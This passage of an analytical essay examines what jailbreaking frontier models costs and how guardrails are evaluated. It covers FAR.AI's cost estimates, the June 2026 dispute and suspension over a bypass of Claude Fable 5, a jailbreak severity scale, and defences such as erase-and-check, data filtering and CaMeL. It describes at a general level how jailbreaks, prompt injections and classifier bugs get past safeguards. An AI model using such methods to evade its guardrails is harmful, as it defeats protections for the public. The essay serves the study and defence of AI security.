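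The gap must exist partly because many people sent a few messages and left. Gray Swan also counts each message as an attempt, so a single conversation that succeeds or fails as a whole may count as several attempts. The targets varied in strength too. But skill is the most likely explanation for much of the gap, because people who have found a method that works can reuse it while others keep failing in the same way.

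What a success rate per attempt implies depends on how success is spread across people. Suppose that one person in ten succeeds on 14 per cent of attempts and the rest never do. The average is still 1.4 per cent, but after 100 attempts a randomly chosen person has only about a 10 per cent chance of having succeeded, compared with 76 per cent if everyone succeeded at the average rate. The lower figure is reassuring for a developer worried about one amateur, but not for a developer with a million users, many of whom will be in the skilled tenth.

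### What happens to the price after the first break

Once someone has paid to find a jailbreak, anyone can copy it, whereas a burglar who opens one safe still has to drill the next. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the cost comes to about $14 each.

In an extreme case from FAR.AI's own work, *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried a jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that someone had posted on social media for the previous model. It worked unchanged on every request they tried and took about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. No developer can repair the copies people already have, so the effort needed to jailbreak them will never go back up.

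Developers who run a model on their own servers can respond to jailbreaks. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about before the maker does. An attacker who uses a jailbreak quietly may keep it, but large-scale use gets noticed, and the developer can cheaply retrain a classifier to block it. The cost of keeping access therefore depends on how long each jailbreak works. At $14,200 apiece, replacing a jailbreak every week would cost about $740,000 a year, compared with $14,200 for one that lasts all year.

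This is the counterpart of the jeweller's alarm, and it suggests that a useful rating should include both how long a break takes to find and how quickly the developer closes it. FAR.AI's price covers only the first. A fast response also works better against some attackers than others. It can ruin a criminal business that needs the model every day, but someone who wants one set of instructions needs the jailbreak for only an afternoon.

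Closing attackers' accounts should also raise the price of a jailbreak, because searching for one produces a lot of suspicious traffic. Gleave thinks bans do little now because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the newest models. If an attacker lost one account and its deposit for every ten combinations tried, the 333 combinations behind FAR.AI's bound would cost as much as about $16,500 more, which would more than double the bound.

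Automation, however, could make guardrails easier to break. FAR.AI's random search requires no jailbreaking skill, only money for queries. If software turned an expert's adaptive methods into a similar routine, hours of skilled work would be a poor measure of how hard a system is to break. Even so, Gleave, who argued for a decade that attackers had the upper hand, now thinks defenders can win on this particular problem, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating through a long, detailed answer while evading several monitors. He excludes requests that have legitimate uses, which are common in cybersecurity.

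### The weakest model available

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. For any task that all four models FAR.AI tested can do, the price of help is therefore the lowest of the four. An attacker need not spend $14,000 on Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 will do the job for $58. FAR.AI makes this argument too, subtitling its announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

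Models with downloadable weights take even less effort to break. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading one and has never needed more than a few hours to break it, and Davies found such models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Weakly guarded models are not reliably the less capable ones, since capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks in Davies's data. He attributes the gains in resistance to the work developers put into guardrails.

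The objection doesn't refute a claim of bounded adequacy. Fable 5's guardrails may keep out everyone with less than a certain budget, whatever its competitors do. But they prevent less harm when other models are easy to break, because they protect only against what Fable 5 can do and those models can't. For the most capable model on the market, that difference may be large at release, and it shrinks each time a weakly guarded competitor catches up.

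## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, it was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the public. An attacker could not expect as much help from Anthropic's older models, so a way around Fable 5's guardrails mattered more than usual. On 12 June, the US government issued an order that took Fable 5 off the market, because Amazon had reported such a way. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both claims could be true, but people drew opposite conclusions from them.

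### The tests before release

The 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's launch announcement are less direct evidence about Fable 5 than they seem. They come from a public bounty in which, according to Fable 5's system card, participants attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, behind similar guardrails. The classifier was the same as Fable 5's, but the probe read Opus 4.8's internal activity. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself was much smaller.

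| Testers | Target | Effort | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar guardrails | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar guardrails | About ten days, plus earlier work | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
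| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5 per cent of a set of short tasks |

The private bounty has the cleanest result but is probably the least informative. In the public bounty, two of 100,000 attempts succeeded. If Fable 5's guardrails were equally strong, and a submission took about as much work as an attempt, there would be a 96 per cent chance that none of 2,000 submissions succeeded. If the guardrails were ten times as easy to break, that chance would still be 67 per cent.

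Anthropic also acknowledged that bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. AISI's experts got further with Fable 5 in a few days than anyone in the private bounty did. AISI warned against treating that time as a measure of the guardrails' strength, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

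Anthropic chose test tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if testers got nothing, the guardrails were the likely reason. It also said it expected its classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. This claim of adequacy is limited to a stated level of skill and amount of time, but it doesn't define "hold up". AISI got answers to dangerous questions within hours, but it had not reliably got the model through a complete attack by the time of release.

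### From release to suspension

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days, mostly from unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's guardrails. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

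Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, and that the caller gave no details of the threat. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

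The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees, from accessing both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

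The government let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July with a new classifier.

### What each side argued

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases because every developer's guardrails have narrow jailbreaks.

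Anthropic later published the comparison behind this argument. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the order seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer them to keep up with attackers. About 100 security professionals also objected to the order in an open letter.

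The administration's case is harder to assess because it reached the public mainly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said that models at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that it could make sure the government's defences were ready. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

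The public evidence about Amazon's report is also one-sided, because the detailed accounts come from Anthropic and from an expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, while Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. A researcher's separate claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 is even harder to judge. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that neither side's technical record was public and that nobody had independently verified the claim or Anthropic's denial.

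### Which claim the bypass refuted

Schneier's short post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says that guardrails meant to prevent anyone from using the model to create cyberattacks were "bypassed within days". This refutes any claim that the guardrails were absolutely adequate, but testers had already got past them before release, and Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, let alone every narrow one. However, Anthropic had also advertised Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use", which customers could easily have taken as a stronger promise than the one in the system card.

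The clean result supported the claim that people like the testers would probably not find a universal jailbreak in the time they had. Amazon's technique doesn't count against this claim if Anthropic is right that it gave access to only one borderline kind of behaviour, because narrower jailbreaks can exist even when testers find no universal one.

The bypass counts against a stricter bounded claim, that no expert could get any blocked help within several days. If Amazon's researchers started on the day of release, they needed at most two days. Anthropic could reply that it had meant only help that was actually dangerous. That is a reasonable promise, but people would have to agree on how dangerous the model's answer was before they could tell whether a bypass had broken the promise.

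The real disagreement was about risk adequacy. Anthropic judged the danger by what came out of the model. By that measure, if an attacker could get the same answers from Haiku 4.5, the uplift and the added harm were close to zero, however many people used the technique. The administration seems to have judged the danger by what was behind the guardrails. Under the official's rule, a bypass of Fable 5 is alarming but the same bypass of GPT-5.5 is not, even if the answers are identical. That rule makes sense if the bypass is a sign of what else might get through, but not if the only harm comes from those answers.

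Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer that worry. Reproducing Amazon's results on weaker models shows that those results didn't require Fable 5's greater capability, but not what the technique could have done if someone had aimed it at flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The statement that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability is itself a negative finding, and its value depends on how hard anyone looked. Anthropic spent two weeks going through the evidence with Amazon and the government, so somebody may well have looked. But the only tests its account describes in any detail are the attempts to reproduce Amazon's results on other models.

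On the other hand, one minor break is weak evidence that a major one is possible. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Even very good guardrails will sometimes let one of those through, as weak ones would, so the break does little to show how good Anthropic's guardrails were. A series of quick breaks, each reaching more dangerous material than the last, would have been much more worrying.

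The administration could still defend a short suspension as a precaution. Officials who had just heard that a new model posed a security threat might reasonably want it offline while they checked, even if they thought the report was probably wrong. That argument justifies a day or two much better than nearly three weeks, during which defenders also lost access to the model. It also doesn't explain why the letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the concern.

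### Was the repair penetrate and patch?

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

This looks much like the cycle that computer security came to reject in the 1970s. The main published figure measures the classifier's success against the one technique everyone already knew about, not against variations of it. The 1 per cent of attempts that the classifier fails to block could still matter if someone kept trying, although they might produce only a vague answer.

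The Commerce Department, which had sent the order, tested both the old guardrails and the new ones through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the guardrails were "extraordinarily strong". But if they thought the same of the old guardrails, their verdict can't be evidence that the repair turned inadequate guardrails into adequate ones.

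The Multics programmers in Phoenix opened a new hole while closing the old ones. Anthropic's new classifier cannot do that if it only adds blocks to those already in place. A retrained version that replaces an earlier classifier could, since it may have become worse at something else. Anthropic calls the new classifier "improved", which could mean either.

Anthropic didn't claim that the repaired system was secure. It repeated that people would find more jailbreaks, and said it wanted to find the serious ones before criminals did. It set up a team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable new models and their guardrails. Anthropic wanted trust in the system to rest on monitoring and a quick response as well as the patch. It is unclear whether the government shared that view, because it lifted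 the controls after getting both the patch and the promises, and Anthropic's account does not show which of them persuaded it.

At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI didn't find one in July either.

### The price of the safety margin

The new classifier made Fable 5 more annoying to use. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often.

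To see what it was giving up, it helps to know what the classifiers are for. Anthropic published a list in July that sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and developing exploits. Professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to tell who they are.
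- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic would allow much of this, but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing security updates. Any block is probably a mistake.

Most of what Amazon's researchers got seems to belong in the third category, which is why Anthropic called the bypass minor. But Anthropic described everything in the report, including the exploit demonstration, as routine defensive work, even though it lists exploit development in the second category, among the things it means to block. The demonstration was harmless judged by uplift, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but the classifiers arguably still should have stopped it.

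A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests. At launch, the classifiers sent less than 5 per cent of sessions to Opus 4.8. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn as conceding that "there might be some benign requests that end up being blocked initially".

Most of the people affected were probably harmless. Suppose that the classifiers intervene in 4 per cent of a million sessions, or 40,000, and that 1,000 of the million involve real attackers. Even if the classifiers catch every attacker, 39,000 of the interventions affect someone else. These people still get an answer, but from a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Such an answer isn't a refusal, which is presumably why these interventions hardly appear in Anthropic's standard test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where Fable 5 refused only 0.01 per cent of prompts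 sent through the programming interface.

The margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 initially passed most requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the classifier block many fewer harmless biology requests than at launch.

Something similar happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, to block the same risky exchanges but allow the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code. So a kind of help that had counted as a bypass in June was at least partly allowed three months later. Anthropic can fairly cite this as support for its view that the help was never very dangerous. But the change also means that the number of breaks can fall even if the guardrails are no harder to beat, because the developer has stopped trying to block some of what used to get through.

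### Scoring a jailbreak

When Amazon made its report, the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that this left developers unsure which findings to fix first and governments unsure when to act. In July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

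- **Capability gain**, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth**, or how many different offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation**, or how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability**, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets none.

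The sum gives a provisional level. Graders can raise it, for example if the developer can't quickly fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, an old logging flaw, is therefore CJS-0 today, even if the technique is public and works the first time.

Amazon's bypass would presumably get the same score from Anthropic. It turned up several vulnerabilities, so it may have had some breadth, and Anthropic officials told the government that it was relatively simple, which suggests high marks on at least one of the last two axes. But none of that would count if the capability gain was zero, so the whole grade depends on the point the two sides disputed. Using the scale would have helped them see where they disagreed, but somebody would still have had to decide whether to score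 the answers Amazon got or the answers the technique might get.

The scores also depend on what other models are available. A jailbreak's capability gain falls whenever another company releases a model that will do the same thing, even though attackers are then no worse off. This is the right way to judge how much one model adds to the danger, but a poor way to judge the overall danger. If every public model gave the same harmful help, a jailbreak of any one of them would score zero.

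The Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry version in November 2026. Ferreira reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way of rating flaws in ordinary software.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from CVSS, which security teams have used for two decades, and from two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. People built both because a severity score doesn't settle either question, and a jailbreak score won't either. A jailbreak score can help a developer decide which report to deal with first, and it might have given the officials and Anthropic a common vocabulary on that Friday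 in June. But it doesn't determine how high a score must be before a government should take a model off the market.

A grade also applies only to a jailbreak that somebody has found and reported. A developer whose known jailbreaks are all CJS-0 may have an undiscovered CJS-4, and the scale may not help the developer find it. The developer can, however, make reporting easier. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 because anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models it affects. Outsiders can then check a grade that Anthropic would otherwise have given its own product in private. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so someone who finds a way past the biology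 guardrails can't use it.

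## Whether verification can be carried over to language models

Severity grades and bounties deal with individual jailbreaks after someone has found them. The critics of the 1970s wanted to rule out whole classes of break-in beforehand by sending every access through a reference monitor. Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for people to analyse completely. A classifier that screens every prompt and answer looks like a modern version of one.

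### The classifier as a reference monitor

Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, so a user's prompt can reach them only through the company's code. That code is supposed to run everything through the classifier, but it is ordinary software and can have bugs. During the bounty on the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced the result to a mistake in its own system, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had correctly flagged it.

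Later designs deliberately relax the first requirement to save money. In a version of its two-stage screening that Anthropic described in January 2026, only about 10 per cent of exchanges reach the more accurate classifier, so it never checks an attacker's request that gets past the first stage. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation. A model with downloadable weights cannot meet the first requirement at all, because whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out.

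The classifier is also largely tamperproof, since users cannot change the numbers that determine its behaviour. But it has to read the attacker's text, and it is itself a language model. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, and compares this with memory corruption, in which an attacker's data can end up running as code. A 1970s kernel compared two security labels, and nothing written in a secret file could affect that comparison. A classifier's verdict depends on what the text says, so an attacker can write text that causes a wrong verdict without tampering with the classifier.

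The third requirement is where the comparison breaks down. Anthropic built the more accurate classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller commercial models, and the cheap one is about a third of that size. Nobody can analyse either completely. The probes that Anthropic added later look more promising. A probe multiplies the model's internal signals $\psi$ by fixed weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

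$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \psi + b)$$

An analyst could understand this formula in an afternoon. But the signals come from the guarded model, so predicting which prompts the probe will catch requires understanding how the whole model turns prompts into signals.

Shrinking a classifier until people could analyse it would probably make it less accurate. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a theorem about filters that read only the prompt. It assumes that some cryptographic puzzles take a fixed amount of computing time to solve. Under that assumption, some models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model has such prompts, and it doesn't cover classifiers that also use the model's answer or internal activity. Still, a mechanism simple enough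 for people to analyse may miss harmful prompts that a capable model can follow.

### No definition of a harmful answer

Even if someone built a classifier small enough to analyse, they would still need a theorem to prove about it, perhaps that it blocks every harmful text. The word "harmful" is the only part of that statement that mathematicians can't make precise.

Anthropic builds its classifier from rules written in ordinary English. In its example for chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include high-school chemistry and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the classifier learns from them. The rules are clear enough to guide this process, but nobody could deduce from them whether a particular paragraph is allowed.

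Anthropic needs a stricter standard to score its red-team tests, so it has a language model write a marking scheme for each dangerous question. In the 2026 tests, an answer counted as harmful if it got at least half the marks that an unguarded model's answer got. This is a sensible way to run a test, but it would be of little use as a specification, because a proof would establish only that two language models agree.

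Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* why it is hard to formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many different facts about the world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations, but the paper warns that it can stop tracking real harm once something optimises against it, as an attacker would.

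Rules about the form of a text are much easier to verify. A simple program can establish that an answer contains no word from a list. But Glukhov and colleagues note that a text can pass every such check and still convey a forbidden meaning.

The armed forces mostly avoided this problem because people made the judgement beforehand. An officer read a report and stamped it secret, so the kernel only had to compare the stamp with a user's clearance. Bell and LaPadula had also defined security, although System Z showed that their definition had gaps. A language model, by contrast, writes a new answer each time, and no one has judged that answer in advance.

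### What certified robustness guarantees

Some researchers have proved theorems about guardrails by aiming for much less. In Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues' *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), the method is called erase-and-check. It starts with any filter that labels prompts harmful or safe, and defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. In the simplest version, all the added tokens come at the end:

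1. Choose the longest addition to defend against, say 20 tokens.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
3. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove the last two, and so on up to 20.
4. Block the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful.

If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. So for a harmful prompt $P$ and any addition $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

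$$\text{filter blocks } P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{erase-and-check blocks } P+\alpha$$

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>90</sup> additions of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover all of them. Within this narrow range, the objection that testers can try only a sample does not apply.

The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy, however. When Kumar and colleagues used the open model Llama 2 as the filter, it caught 92 per cent of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. A smaller model they trained for the task caught all 120 of its test prompts. Those rates hold against every addition within the limit, but they come from ordinary testing. By the rule of three, a filter that catches 120 out of 120 could still miss about 2.5 per cent of similar prompts, and an attacker could use one of those without adding anything.

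More checks also cause more false alarms. With Llama 2 and a limit of 20 tokens, the method blocked about 3 per cent of harmless prompts. Anthropic's 2026 system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries in a month of real use, although the comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

If the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere in the prompt, the method has to try every way of removing them. For a 20-token prompt, there are about 60,000 ways to remove up to six tokens. For a 100-token prompt, there are about 1.3 billion. Even with the faster filter, the time per prompt in Kumar and colleagues' tests rose steeply:

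| Added tokens covered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 0.32 seconds |
| 4 | 4.59 seconds |
| 6 | 28.11 seconds |

Six tokens are only four or five words, and current models accept prompts of up to a million tokens. A more serious limit is that removing the additions must leave the original harmful prompt unchanged. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself for future work, but rewording alone made a large difference in Angell and colleagues' tests.

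Later certificates have similar limits. SmoothLLM, another defence, makes small changes to the characters of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. This is rarely true in practice, according to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which instead assumes that the attack then fails with high probability, based on how known attacks behave. The resulting certificate is more believable but depends partly on the attacks that researchers have already seen. The defence in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, but its certificate also covers only a limited number of changes to the prompt.

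A developer would like to know that no prompt can elicit dangerous help from a model, but the certificates establish only that if the filter catches a prompt, it also catches certain near-copies of it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total.

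The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of threat-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

The computing needed to reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filtering is still cheap in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the harder part, since the test and dataset they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment on models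 trained without viral proteins, restoring the lost ability cost about $80 even for the largest model.

Other methods may make it harder for an attacker to restore the missing knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, this made learning medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine, and actively suppressed the knowledge during training. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore it as after filtering alone.

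Someone who can only send prompts to a company's server usually can't fine-tune the model in this way. Filtering makes a jailbreak less valuable to that attacker, because the model can reveal less. In the formula for expected harm, filtering lowers the uplift $u_i$ even if the chance of a break, $p_i$, stays the same.

But a filtered model can still use what it reads. O'Brien's models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and a model that searches the web may find such a passage. If it does, the attacker could have found the passage too, so the uplift may be small. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

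It is easy to check whether a training set contains a particular document, but deciding which documents are dangerous still requires a definition or a classifier to replace it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that when O'Brien's classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous biology documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Mistakes in filtering training data are probably harder to exploit than mistakes in screening prompts, because an attacker can't usually keep submitting documents until one gets through.

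### Enforcing limits outside the model

A model that can send emails or run code may do damage through those tools, but a program outside the model can check each use of them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that does this to stop prompt injections.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the client named in some meeting notes, and an outsider has hidden an instruction in the notes to send it elsewhere. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address, but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks a policy, such as one that allows confidential reports to go only to addresses in the company's directory.

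This interpreter is much closer to a reference monitor than a classifier is. It checks every use of a tool, the hidden instruction can't change its code, and programmers can analyse it. Its policies concern where data comes from and where it may go, so nobody has to define harm. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections and completed about as many tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and its security as substantially better than that of three simpler defences.

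Williams-King and colleagues' history of memory corruption suggests why this approach is attractive. Decades of work on securing C and C++ programs had little success, and memory errors still make up about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on someone writing good policies. Planted text may still mislead the second model, for instance into putting a false figure in a summary. CaMeL's main limit as a guardrail against misuse is that it protects a trusted user from outsiders, whereas guardrails on biological weapons have to protect everyone else from the user. If the dangerous help is a plain text answer, the model doesn't need a tool, so the interpreter has nothing to block.

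### Giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users

A developer that can't trust every user can give different users different levels of access, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The rule that keeps out unapproved accounts is precise enough to verify.

Such a rule is more useful if the public model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data and give it access to a database of the missing material only when it is serving trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for vetted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that one form of this technique removes the targeted knowledge with less damage to other abilities than filtering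 does, and still works when some of the data is mislabeled. A proof about the server could establish which version a user reaches, but only tests can show how much dangerous knowledge the public version retains.

Vetting establishes who someone is more easily than what they will do. It also doesn't stop intruders who take over an approved account. Even precise rules can be impractical, as Anthropic found when the US order of June 2026 made access depend on nationality.

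### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous AI system, and that its developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

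The proof is about the world model, so it applies to reality only to the extent that the world model is accurate. In a simple example from the paper, the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A system that is provably safe in the world model is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 99 per cent at an error rate of one in 100,000 per step, but only 37 per cent at one in 1,000.

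Dalrymple and colleagues also grade the alternatives. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with a form of automated red teaming at level 4 and strong guarantees starting at level 8. Anthropic's classifiers can fairly be described as natural-language rules interpreted by an opaque AI, which are at level 2 on their scale for specifications, which runs from 0 to 7.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Finally, they argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans dangerous to humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

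This last reply is more convincing for an AI that acts by itself than for a chatbot. The harm from a chatbot's answer depends on what someone later does with it, and a question about lethal doses may come from a nurse or a poisoner. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety under each. If that set includes the poisoner's, the verifier would have to reject answers on much of toxicology, even when a nurse is asking.

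Critics can also object that nobody knows how to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty but reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification or objective. Testers and developers can red team without one by judging answers case by case, although they often disagree.

The programme is more plausible for narrow tasks. If an AI translates a program from C to Rust, the specification can require both versions to behave the same way. The researchers also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would block one way of acting on a jailbroken model's instructions, so it could help make the risk acceptable without making the model harder to jailbreak.

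### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues expected that AI could take over much of the specialised work of writing proofs. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs, including proofs of hard research problems. People don't have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step. People can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code, which makes it the kind of small, analysable mechanism that Anderson's panel wanted.

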